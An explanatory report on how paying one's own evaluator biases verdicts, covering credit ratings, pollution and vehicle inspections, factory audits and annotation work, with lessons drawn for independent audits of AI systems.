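Fitch was a minor agency until the 1990s, when it began to grow through mergers and new business. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how competition affected the ratings that S&P and Moody's issued between 1995 and 2006.

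The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was larger. When its share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) larger, their ratings of companies were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to about one in nine when Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and accounted for changes in their finances. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.

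The loss of information seems more serious. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Ratings also became less closely related to bond yields.

Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so weakened its reason to protect one. They consider this more likely than ratings shopping, because an issuer of corporate bonds could not escape a rating from Moody's or S&P by hiring Fitch. Their study isolates the effect of the number of competitors, so it provides little evidence about fees that depend on a verdict.

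Even the effect of competition is in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share but adjusted differently for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between that share and ratings. Fitch did not enter industries at random, so the results depend heavily on how well each study accounts for the reasons Fitch grew faster in some of them. Becker and Milbourn tried to address this by predicting Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995. They also cite a contrary finding by other researchers, that ratings became more informative when S&P began rating insurers, which previously had only one rating agency. It is therefore hard to conclude from corporate bonds that an extra evaluator generally makes verdicts more lenient.

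### Large clients and payments for other services

If the prospect of future business makes an evaluator lenient, its largest clients should get the most lenient evaluations. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) cites two studies with results of this kind. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received higher ratings, and Efing and Hau found that ratings were higher for issuers that brought an agency more of this kind of business. Both results fit the idea that agencies favour valuable customers, but large issuers may differ from small ones in other ways, including the quality of their loans. Neither result separates the effect of the fee for the current deal from the effect of the prospect of future deals.

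Baghai and Becker had better data on what issuers paid agencies. Rating agencies also sell services such as risk management consulting, and in 2010 India's securities regulator made them disclose how much of their income from each issuer came from these services. Many Indian companies had ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare two agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year, when the company paid only one of them for other services.

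The agency with the extra income rated the company 0.3 notches higher on average. The difference grew with the amount paid and was especially large near important thresholds, such as the line between investment grade and junk. Companies that bought the extra services defaulted more often within a year than other companies with the same rating, and the excess rose with the amount they paid. This indicates that the higher ratings were inaccurate.

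This is some of the strongest evidence that pay can depend on a favorable rating without an explicit agreement. The disclosures did not tie the consulting fee to a rating, and the agencies ran their consulting through separate subsidiaries and had rules meant to shield the rating analysts. However, the study isolates the commercial relationship better than it establishes cause and effect. A company might buy consulting from the agency that already rates it most generously, which would also produce higher ratings and more defaults.

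A smaller American study, by Butler and Cornaggia, found no relation between what issuers paid the agencies and the ratings they received. But Baghai and Becker point out that its margins of error were wide. Their own estimate may be too low, because the agencies knew by then that their income from each client would become public.

The agencies also offer a consulting service that can compromise a later rating. For a fee, an agency will tell a company what rating it could expect if it carried out a merger or bought back its shares. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, worried that an agency that had in effect promised a rating would feel strong pressure to deliver it. Fitch's chief executive had said in 2001 that the firm had considered offering such a service and seen the conflict of interest, but Fitch launched one in 2002.

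### What analysts added to the model

The largest departures from a stated standard are in the ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the figures that one of the three main agencies had used to rate them. This let them compare the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's model supported with the size the agency approved.

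The model looked fairly conventional. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.49 with the actual AAA tranches. Analysts had adjusted the model's results, and 84 per cent of their adjustments made the AAA tranche larger. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 per cent of the deal to the AAA tranche.

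Analysts added most to the AAA tranche where the model supported the smallest one. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA tranche of 42.6 per cent, and analysts added 26.8 percentage points, bringing it to 69.4 per cent. In the top fifth, where the model supported about 85 per cent, they added essentially nothing. As a result, deals with very different contents had AAA tranches of similar size.

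Griffin and Tang tested several legitimate reasons for the adjustments, such as an experienced manager or insurance that the model left out, and none explained the pattern. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which would be unlikely if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes.

The agency had also relaxed the standard it fed into the model. Only 1.4 per cent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the agency's published limit on the chance of default for AAA. More than nine in ten met only the limit for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either practice, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

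These findings don't isolate a cause, because all the deals came from one agency that was paid in broadly the same way throughout, so there is no group with a different kind of fee for comparison. They show that the agency's discretion was large and usually favoured the client, but not that anyone set out to deceive. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC reviewed more than two million emails and that the signs of misconduct were mainly a few embarrassing messages. Analysts who had sincerely convinced themselves that a series of small allowances was justified would have left much the same record.

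*Rating Shopping or Catering?* comes closer to identifying a cause. It found that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating. The opposite would be expected if arrangers had simply picked the more lenient agency and hidden the other's view. The study also found that an agency adjusted its results upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. This suggests that the agencies matched each other's leniency to keep business, as one would expect when losing a client means losing a fee, though the study did not vary the fee itself.

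Ratings shopping seems to have mattered more in other parts of the market. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) quotes a study of mortgage-backed securities which found that, below AAA, tranches with one rating had much higher losses than tranches with several.

### The case for issuer-pays

Mandel defends issuer-pays in a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, and argues that ratings kept borrowers in the right order even in the worst-hit markets. Mandel combined figures that Moody's and S&P had reported to the SEC to show how many of the securities they rated in 2006 defaulted within ten years.

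| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage-backed securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Default rates rise with each step down the scale, so an investor choosing between two mortgage-backed securities would have done better with the higher-rated one. But the rates were far too high for the grades. S&P describes an AAA bond as one that could withstand a downturn like the Great Depression, yet about a fifth of the securities in the top group defaulted. A fund that may buy only bonds above a certain grade needs that grade to mean a fixed level of risk, not just less risk than the grades below it. Any pass-or-fail verdict needs a fixed standard for the same reason.

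Mandel also argues that investors correct for some of the bias. They trust a security less if only one agency has rated it, and they demand higher interest on bonds whose ratings look inflated. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite Kronlund's study of corporate bonds, which had a similar result. This protects investors who can spot the inflation, but a capital rule that refers to a rating doesn't adjust for it.

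Making investors pay would introduce conflicts of its own. When a bond goes on sale, its buyers would like a low rating, because it gets them a higher interest rate. Once they own the bond, they would like the agency to be slow to downgrade it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which the position of participants' investor client biased their ratings. The bias was weaker when the company they rated had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating.

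Lucas, who worked at Moody's for many years, argues that bad ratings can outlast the incentive to produce them. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds (bonds backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit) in 2006 and almost none in 2008. S&P therefore had no new fees to win by keeping its ratings of the old bonds high, and it needed to repair its reputation. Yet it was slow to downgrade them. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of a group of 400 bonds would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated a third of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA.

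In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them eventually did. S&P rated 39 of them as investment grade. Lucas was an analyst at UBS at the time, so he is comparing S&P with his own employer, but the losses support the comparison. He concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Each downgrade was also an admission that S&P had been wrong, and from outside, reluctance to admit this would look much like lack of skill. Lucas also still blames the issuer-pays model. He thinks that decades of serving issuers let S&P make money without being good at credit analysis, so it lost the ability. If he is right, a fairer fee would take years to improve the ratings, because the agency would first have to rebuild its expertise.

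Studies disagree about whether investor-paid ratings are better than issuer-paid ones. Baghai and Becker cite two studies that found investor-paid ratings more precise, but *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* found that agencies became more accurate after they switched to charging issuers. The evidence against issuer-paid ratings is stronger for complex structured deals than for ordinary corporate bonds. In structured deals, the client could choose the rater and control the information.

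### The 2008 agreement on fees

In June 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, announced an agreement with the three big agencies, according to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008). It ended an inquiry that had begun the previous August. The agencies agreed to start charging for their initial reviews of mortgage-backed securities and to keep the fee whether or not the arranger hired them, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Rating Firms Agree to Procedural Changes* (2008). They also agreed to disclose which deals arrangers had submitted for review, so that investors could see when an arranger had consulted one agency and hired another.

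The agreement was meant to let a strict agency earn a living from reviews even if arrangers seldom chose it for the final rating. Rhode reported in *An agency for change* that some market observers objected that this left the central problem in place, because issuers would still pay for ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that the agreement prevented fees that depended on which rating the agency gave, but allowed a further fee when the arranger chose to publish the rating, so an agency still earned more if it was chosen.

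Lucas says the reform did not work. Arrangers already knew which agencies were strict and had no reason to pay for a review they expected to dislike. The review fee protected an agency only if an arranger asked it for a review, and arrangers still chose which agencies to ask.

No study has measured the agreement's effect on ratings in a normal market. This would have been difficult at first, because hardly anyone was issuing subprime mortgage bonds by the time it was signed. Lucas's account of how arrangers behave is plausible and comes from an insider, but it does not compare the periods before and after the agreement.

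Regulators then tried to make shopping more visible. In 2009 the SEC proposed that issuers disclose the preliminary ratings they had obtained, but it never adopted the rule. Its 2014 rules require disclosure only after an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating, so investors still cannot see the ratings it turned down. A 2010 rule gave agencies access to data on structured deals they had not been hired to rate. The SEC hoped they would publish unsolicited, less flattering ratings. Lucas thinks they have probably published none, since nobody would pay them for the work.

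Congress had meanwhile made it easier for new agencies to enter the market. Lucas reports that The Wall Street Journal later examined 30,000 ratings and found that the newcomers tended to rate the same bonds higher than the three big agencies did. A new firm with no track record has little to offer an issuer besides higher ratings. The SEC has also considered having a central body assign agencies to deals, which would take the choice away from the issuer.

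### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as an arranger before 2008. There are only a few large developers, so losing one could hurt an auditor as badly as losing an arranger hurt a rating agency. An auditor may also sell a developer advice on safeguards that the auditor will later judge, which is the kind of relationship Baghai and Becker studied. If governments require a private assessor's approval before a model is released, or accept that approval as a defence in court, McGuire's warning about selling licences would apply to AI as well.

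The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking whether an evaluation was right. Bond defaults are public, and agencies must report to the SEC how their ratings turned out, whereas many AI failures go unseen or uncounted. Checking a bond rating can still take a long time, because agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before they mature. Developers replace AI models far sooner than that.

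Researchers could also compare a credit rating with a second opinion. Jiang and colleagues used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's, Baghai and Becker compared agencies that had rated the same company, and Lucas could look up the market prices of mortgage bonds. In AI, two auditors rarely grade the same version of a model on the same scale, and no market puts a price on the chance that a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

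If an auditor flags a fault and the developer fixes it before release, the system may never cause harm, and an outsider cannot tell whether the warning was justified. If the auditor passes the system and no harm is seen, the system may have been safe, it may have avoided harm by luck, or harm may have gone unrecorded. Economists needed long lists of defaults to find a bias of a fraction of a notch in credit ratings. A bias of similar size in AI audits could persist for years without anyone being able to measure it.

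## Field evidence on inspectors chosen by the inspected

Pollution audits are easier to check than AI audits because a second inspector can return to the same factory a few days later, sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the readings. Economists arranged this in Gujarat, India, in a randomised experiment that also changed who chose the auditors and how they were paid. Studies of car emissions tests and factory audits cover many more inspections, but none assigned the payment arrangement at random.

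### The usual audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, concerned that the board's own inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits, required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to both the plant and the board.

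The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. Textile plants were by far the most common kind of plant in the study, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, an auditor who took every sample would often have lost money, so many auditors presumably did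 not take them all.

The low prices hurt honest auditors most. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers for the experiment's funder, says that many of the auditors with the best reputations at the board had cut back or closed their audit business. They said they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Some evidence suggested that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but the premium was evidently too small to keep them in the market.

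### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed scheme and left the other 240 in the usual one.

In the reformed scheme, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, made unannounced back-checks on a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. The auditors knew that back-checks were possible but not when they would happen.

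In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by comparing auditors' readings with the colleges' back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees. Paying for accuracy avoided the incentive to exaggerate that a bonus for finding breaches would have created.

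Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the usual scheme. Auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay or their standing with the board. The researchers therefore had a second measurement of pollution under both schemes.

### Readings just under the limit

The limit for suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the usual scheme reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded it, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors also reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks.

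The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-check readings did not. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, both sets would have shown the cluster. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which is odd if the auditors were only hiding bad results. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring the smoke. Some auditors were therefore skipping the work as well as suppressing bad results, and a client who only wants a pass has no reason to object to either.

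The problem extended to all eight air and water pollutants in the comparison. According to the back-checks, about 44 per cent of readings in the usual scheme should have been over the limit, but auditors reported less than 16 per cent. Auditors therefore falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The reform reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

Some false reporting continued under the reformed scheme. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants in the band just under the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 14 per cent in that band.

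The reform changed how the same audit firms reported, so its effect did not come simply from attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked in both schemes at once. When the researchers compared each firm's readings across the two schemes, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if the plant was in the reformed scheme.

About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. The share that filed was similar in both schemes, and the main result on false compliance held when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that filed.

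### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme than at plants in the usual scheme. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual scheme also influenced the result. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

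The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above them. Truthful reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them. When the board's own inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, but above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

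The researchers also ran a parallel trial in which the board inspected some plants more often. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and the board issued more citations, but a preliminary analysis found no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about half the size of the one from the audit reform. Both estimates are imprecise, so they do not establish that improving audits cuts pollution more than adding inspections does.

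### What the timing of the bonus can show

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also expected some parts not to work on their own. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with back-checks. With higher fees but no checks, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants.

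The experiment could have changed the flagging threshold in two ways. Random assignment and the central pool removed the reward for passing a plant, and back-checks raised the chance of exposure. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, so it is weak evidence for proposals to pay AI auditors from a central pool without back-checks.

The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the other parts. From the beginning, auditors in the reformed scheme reported more pollution than those in the usual scheme, so the other parts seem to have had an effect without the bonus. The readings in the reformed scheme then gradually fell, probably because plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the reformed scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual scheme.

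The jump suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but every auditor in the reformed scheme became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the jump. For example, the researchers had just applied the accuracy formula to the first year's readings to show auditors how it worked, and some auditors may have responded to seeing their scores. The usual scheme also had no back-checks in the first year, so the analysis has to rely on what auditors reported rather than on how accurate their reports were.

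### What the reform cost

The report to the funder estimates that proper auditing cost about $400 more per plant each year and that the back-checks cost another $180. The journal article estimates the full cost at about $1,300 per plant, including pollution-control equipment, and the benefit at $7,300.

The estimate of the benefit is much less reliable than the estimate of the cost. The researchers valued cleaner air and water using the pollution charges that China and Colombia levy. More than 60 per cent of the estimated benefit comes from lower particulate emissions, although the experiment found no significant fall in air pollutants as a group. The researchers say they cannot rule out that the reform brought no net benefit to society.

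### Car emissions tests

Many American states require drivers to have their cars tested for emissions, and private garages often do the testing. In California, these garages passed too many cars, even though a garage can earn money by repairing a car it fails. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that customers could generally give inspectors a reason to help cars pass.

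Inspectors could help a car pass by warming up the engine before measuring the exhaust, or by being lenient when they checked the emissions equipment under the bonnet. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver. Hubbard compared these results with those from private inspections and estimated that private inspectors' actions cut the failure rate from about 40 to about 20 per cent. Some owners may have had their cars tuned before a scheduled test, which could account for part of the difference.

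One exception supports the idea that inspectors were serving their customers. Newer cars tested at new-car dealers were no less likely to fail than those tested by the state. Warranties covered emissions repairs on these cars, so a failure cost the owner little.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) examined how much repeat business a garage lost by failing a car. The study covered 7,519 cars tested at 29 firms in Fresno in 1992 and traced many of them to their previous test in 1990. Among owners who used one of these firms both times, 72 per cent returned to the same firm if their car had passed, compared with 56 per cent if it had failed. In a fuller model that also accounted for prices and the type of firm, Hubbard estimated that customers were 30 per cent more likely to return after a pass.

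Firms with higher failure rates also attracted fewer customers, which suggests that word spread among them. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm $97.69 a month in inspection revenue and $46.71 in profit. A related paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, put the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month. Garages therefore had a reason to be lenient even when customers offered no bribe.

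### Competition for drivers in New York

If garages are lenient because they fear losing customers, they should be more lenient when customers have other garages nearby. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 28 million inspections at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

New York suits the question because the state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete by charging less. A customer's future business, which implicitly depended on the test result, was worth far more to a station than the fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and garages typically made a gross margin of about half on such work.

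Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, that is about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and later ones had less.

Stations do not choose their locations at random, and cars in crowded areas might be in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also tested whether the effect disappeared where stations had less reason to fear losing customers, as it should if that fear was the cause. It did disappear at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, and for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

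The best evidence of manipulation comes from a difference in the test rules for older and newer cars. The tests read fault codes from the car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but the computer then shows some self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer cars could have only one, which made the trick harder. Nearby competitors raised the pass rate for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Real differences in the condition of cars are unlikely to change so abruptly at the 2001 model year.

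New stations responded to nearby competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones. Where they had no competitors nearby, they were slightly stricter than established stations. New stations may therefore become lenient when they have to win customers from competitors, and the same could happen to new AI auditors.

Enforcement did not remove the effect. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues did not retest cars, so their figures show how leniency varied with competition but not how many cars wrongly passed.

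### Factory audits for global brands

Companies that buy clothes, toys or electronics from factories abroad often require those factories to follow a code of conduct on child labour, wages, working hours and safety, and hire auditors to check that they do. Wrongly passing a factory can be deadly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard, and weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited, trapped some of them.

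*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the result.

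The brand usually decided who would pay, and interviewees said that a factory's record did not drive the decision. This makes it less likely that supplier-paid audits found fewer violations because brands had asked only their best suppliers to pay. However, the study had no back-checks, so a low count could mean that the auditor overlooked violations or that the factory had fewer of them that year.

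Auditors also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look for what they found last time or grow close to the managers. Gujarat's rule against auditing a plant for more than three years in a row was meant to prevent such familiarity, but it did little good while plants could also choose the next auditor.

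Auditors with more training in auditing itself also found more violations, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), while those with higher academic qualifications did not find significantly more. Auditors therefore probably miss some violations because they lack skill, which changing how they are paid would not fix. In *Code Contingencies* (2016), the same researchers found that factories also improved more when their auditors were highly trained.

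Even an outside auditor with no wish to please the factory may do as little work as the contract allows. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones from outside firms. A bad audit can hurt the brand, because a scandal at a supplier can damage its name, and the brand can supervise its own employees more closely than a contractor's.

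### How the effects compare

The Gujarat and California results allow a rough comparison because each sets hired inspectors' verdicts against measurements by someone the client did not choose. The last column gives the share of failures missing from the hired inspectors' results.

| | Failures by outside measurement | Failures by hired inspectors | Share of failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, particulates, usual scheme | 59% | 7% | 88% |
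| Gujarat, all pollutants, usual scheme | 44.3% | 15.5% | 65% |
| Gujarat, all pollutants, reformed scheme | 38.5% | 33.1% | 14% |
| California cars | 40% | 20% | 50% |

These are net figures, so a few false alarms could hide some additional wrongful passes. The arrangements behind them also differ in much more than pay. The New York estimate does not belong in the table because it measures the effect of one more competitor, and the supply-chain study counts violations without an outside measurement to compare them with. There is also no sensible way to convert any of these results into credit-rating notches.

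### What AI evaluation has in common with these inspections

Like the owner of a car or a polluting plant, an AI developer often pays for its own inspection and wants to pass, while a wrongful pass mainly harms other people. AI auditors have so few potential clients that losing one would hurt them more than it would hurt a garage that inspects cars.

Factory audits suggest that the buyer of an AI system, rather than its developer, could pay for the audit. Like a clothing brand, a company that builds a purchased AI system into its own products may lose customers if its supplier's failures become public. It therefore has more reason than the developer to want an accurate audit, though it may still care too little about harm to people who are not its customers.

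Some AI tests also have a sharp pass mark. If a standard allowed a model to comply with at most 1 per cent of dangerous requests, an outsider could look for a cluster of scores at 0.9 per cent. This would require many scores, but few companies build the most advanced models. It would also be little help with the part of an audit that resembles a factory inspection, in which someone judges whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

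Back-checks could be more precise for AI than they were in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions changed from day to day and two honest readings could differ. A second AI evaluator can run the same questions on the same version of a model, provided the developer keeps that version available and gives both evaluators the same access. Repeating the test would expose a score that the first evaluator had invented or adjusted, but both evaluators would miss a dangerous fault that the questions didn't reveal.

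## Data annotation paid per accepted task

Data vendors check their annotators all the time, whereas pollution auditors in Gujarat worked for years without back-checks. A vendor may give the same item to several people and compare their answers, or include a question whose answer it already knows. These checks catch careless work, but they also compare an annotator's answer with the one the client expects. An annotator who thinks the task itself is wrong can therefore fail the check by saying so, and may lose her pay.

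### How a task reaches an annotator

In a common chatbot training task, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers, chooses the better answer and explains why. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a model to give answers that people approve of.

Google bought annotation from Scale AI, which recruits annotators through its own platforms, Outlier and Remotasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. It reports that Outlier's projects have code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, that most workers don't know who the client is, and that they must sign non-disclosure agreements.

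An Outlier annotator first learns the project's rules, and workers say this time is mostly unpaid. A timer starts when she opens a task. After she submits an answer, software or a human reviewer checks it and may send it back for correction. Once the vendor delivers the work, the developer can run its own checks, so an answer that passed the earlier review can still fail.

Anyone who wants to question the task has to go back up the same chain. The annotators interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* blamed unclear instructions, poor raw data and clumsy tools for most of their missed targets, but said their feedback rarely got through. Only one described a client adopting his suggestion, which was about the design of the client's software.

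### What a rejection costs

A worker whose task is rejected usually loses the fee or has to redo the work without pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site that has since closed, a rejection also lowered her approval rating, the share of her submissions that requesters had accepted. Requesters often used these ratings to decide who could work on their tasks.

For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), researchers recruited annotators through Prolific. They required more than 300 past submissions and an acceptance rate above 95 per cent. If they rejected someone's annotations, they barred that person from later batches. Annotators earned about £20 an hour on average. With one exception, the researchers still paid everyone who finished, including people whose annotations they left out of the final data.

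With a cut-off like this, a few rejections can disqualify a worker. A worker with 16 rejections in 400 submissions has an acceptance rate of 96 per cent, and five more rejections in a row would put her below 95.

Work can be rejected even when the worker has done nothing wrong. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 437 comments that Mechanical Turk workers had posted about the site's participation agreement. They traced unfair rejections to badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors and malicious requesters. In Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, workers complained of requesters who rejected submissions because of the requesters' own errors, or gave "Wrong Answer" as the only explanation.

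Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only work that showed no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise workers for mistakes caused by unclear instructions. But Amazon left the decision to the requester and, under the Mechanical Turk participation agreement, was not responsible for resolving disputes. A requester could reverse a rejection within 30 days, so a worker's appeal went to the same requester who had rejected the work. TurkerView, a website not affiliated with Amazon, gave workers and requesters a place to discuss disputes.

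It is hard to say how often requesters rejected work. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites a 2015 survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid. That figure is compatible with a low rejection rate. If requesters reject 1 per cent of submissions at random, about 95 per cent of workers will have had at least one rejection by their 300th task. Even so, such widespread experience of rejection may be enough to make workers cautious.

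### Disputes at Outlier and Remotasks

Workers told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier paid a reduced rate for tasks that overran their time limit, and that some projects paid nothing for a task still unfinished when the extra time ran out. An American teacher with a PhD described spending two hours reworking a document after the system found two problems in it. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and faced no pay when the time ran out. A worker in India said that Outlier suspended their account for an unspecified policy breach and never paid the $20 to $30 it owed. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

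The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* (2026), which reached 1,000 signatures in July, makes similar allegations. Its author claims to have lost $170 when Outlier closed an account overnight, and alleges that hundreds of contractors have lost their balances without explanation or a chance to appeal. The signatures show support for the complaint but don't verify any of the cases.

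Annotators in Kenya say that Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 while it still owed them money. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that the parent company replied that it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Both sides could be telling the truth if they disagree about which tasks count as completed.

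In December 2024 a former contractor, Steve McKinney, sued Scale in San Francisco, alleging among other things that it docked workers' pay when tasks ran longer than it had estimated. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has preliminarily approved the settlement, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an account by the employment law firm King & Siegel. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

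The main dispute in the case was whether annotators were employees or independent contractors. California employees are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, so if annotators were employees, less of their pay could depend on whether someone accepted each task. The settlement did not resolve this. In May 2025, Clarkson Law Firm filed a similar class action for workers against another vendor, Surge AI.

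A complaint against Scale alleges that workers who voice concerns about conditions, pay or processes are more likely to lose their positions, according to Clarkson Law Firm, which filed it. No court has ruled on this allegation. If it is true, an annotator who flags a problem with a task could lose much more than the fee for it.

### The price of a flag

Suppose an annotator is comparing two chatbot answers in an hour-long task that pays $15. She realises that the prompt is garbled and neither answer makes sense, but the instructions require her to choose one. If she chooses one and writes a plausible explanation, the platform will accept her work 90 per cent of the time, so she can expect $13.50. If she reports the task as flawed, the platform will accept the report and pay her in full only half the time, so she can expect $7.50, which is $6 less.

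These numbers are invented, since platforms do not generally publish how often they accept such reports. The example shows that a platform can pay for some reports and still discourage annotators from making them. To remove the difference, the platform would have to accept 90 per cent of reports or pay $27 for each one it accepts. A $27 payment would also tempt annotators to report tasks that have nothing wrong with them.

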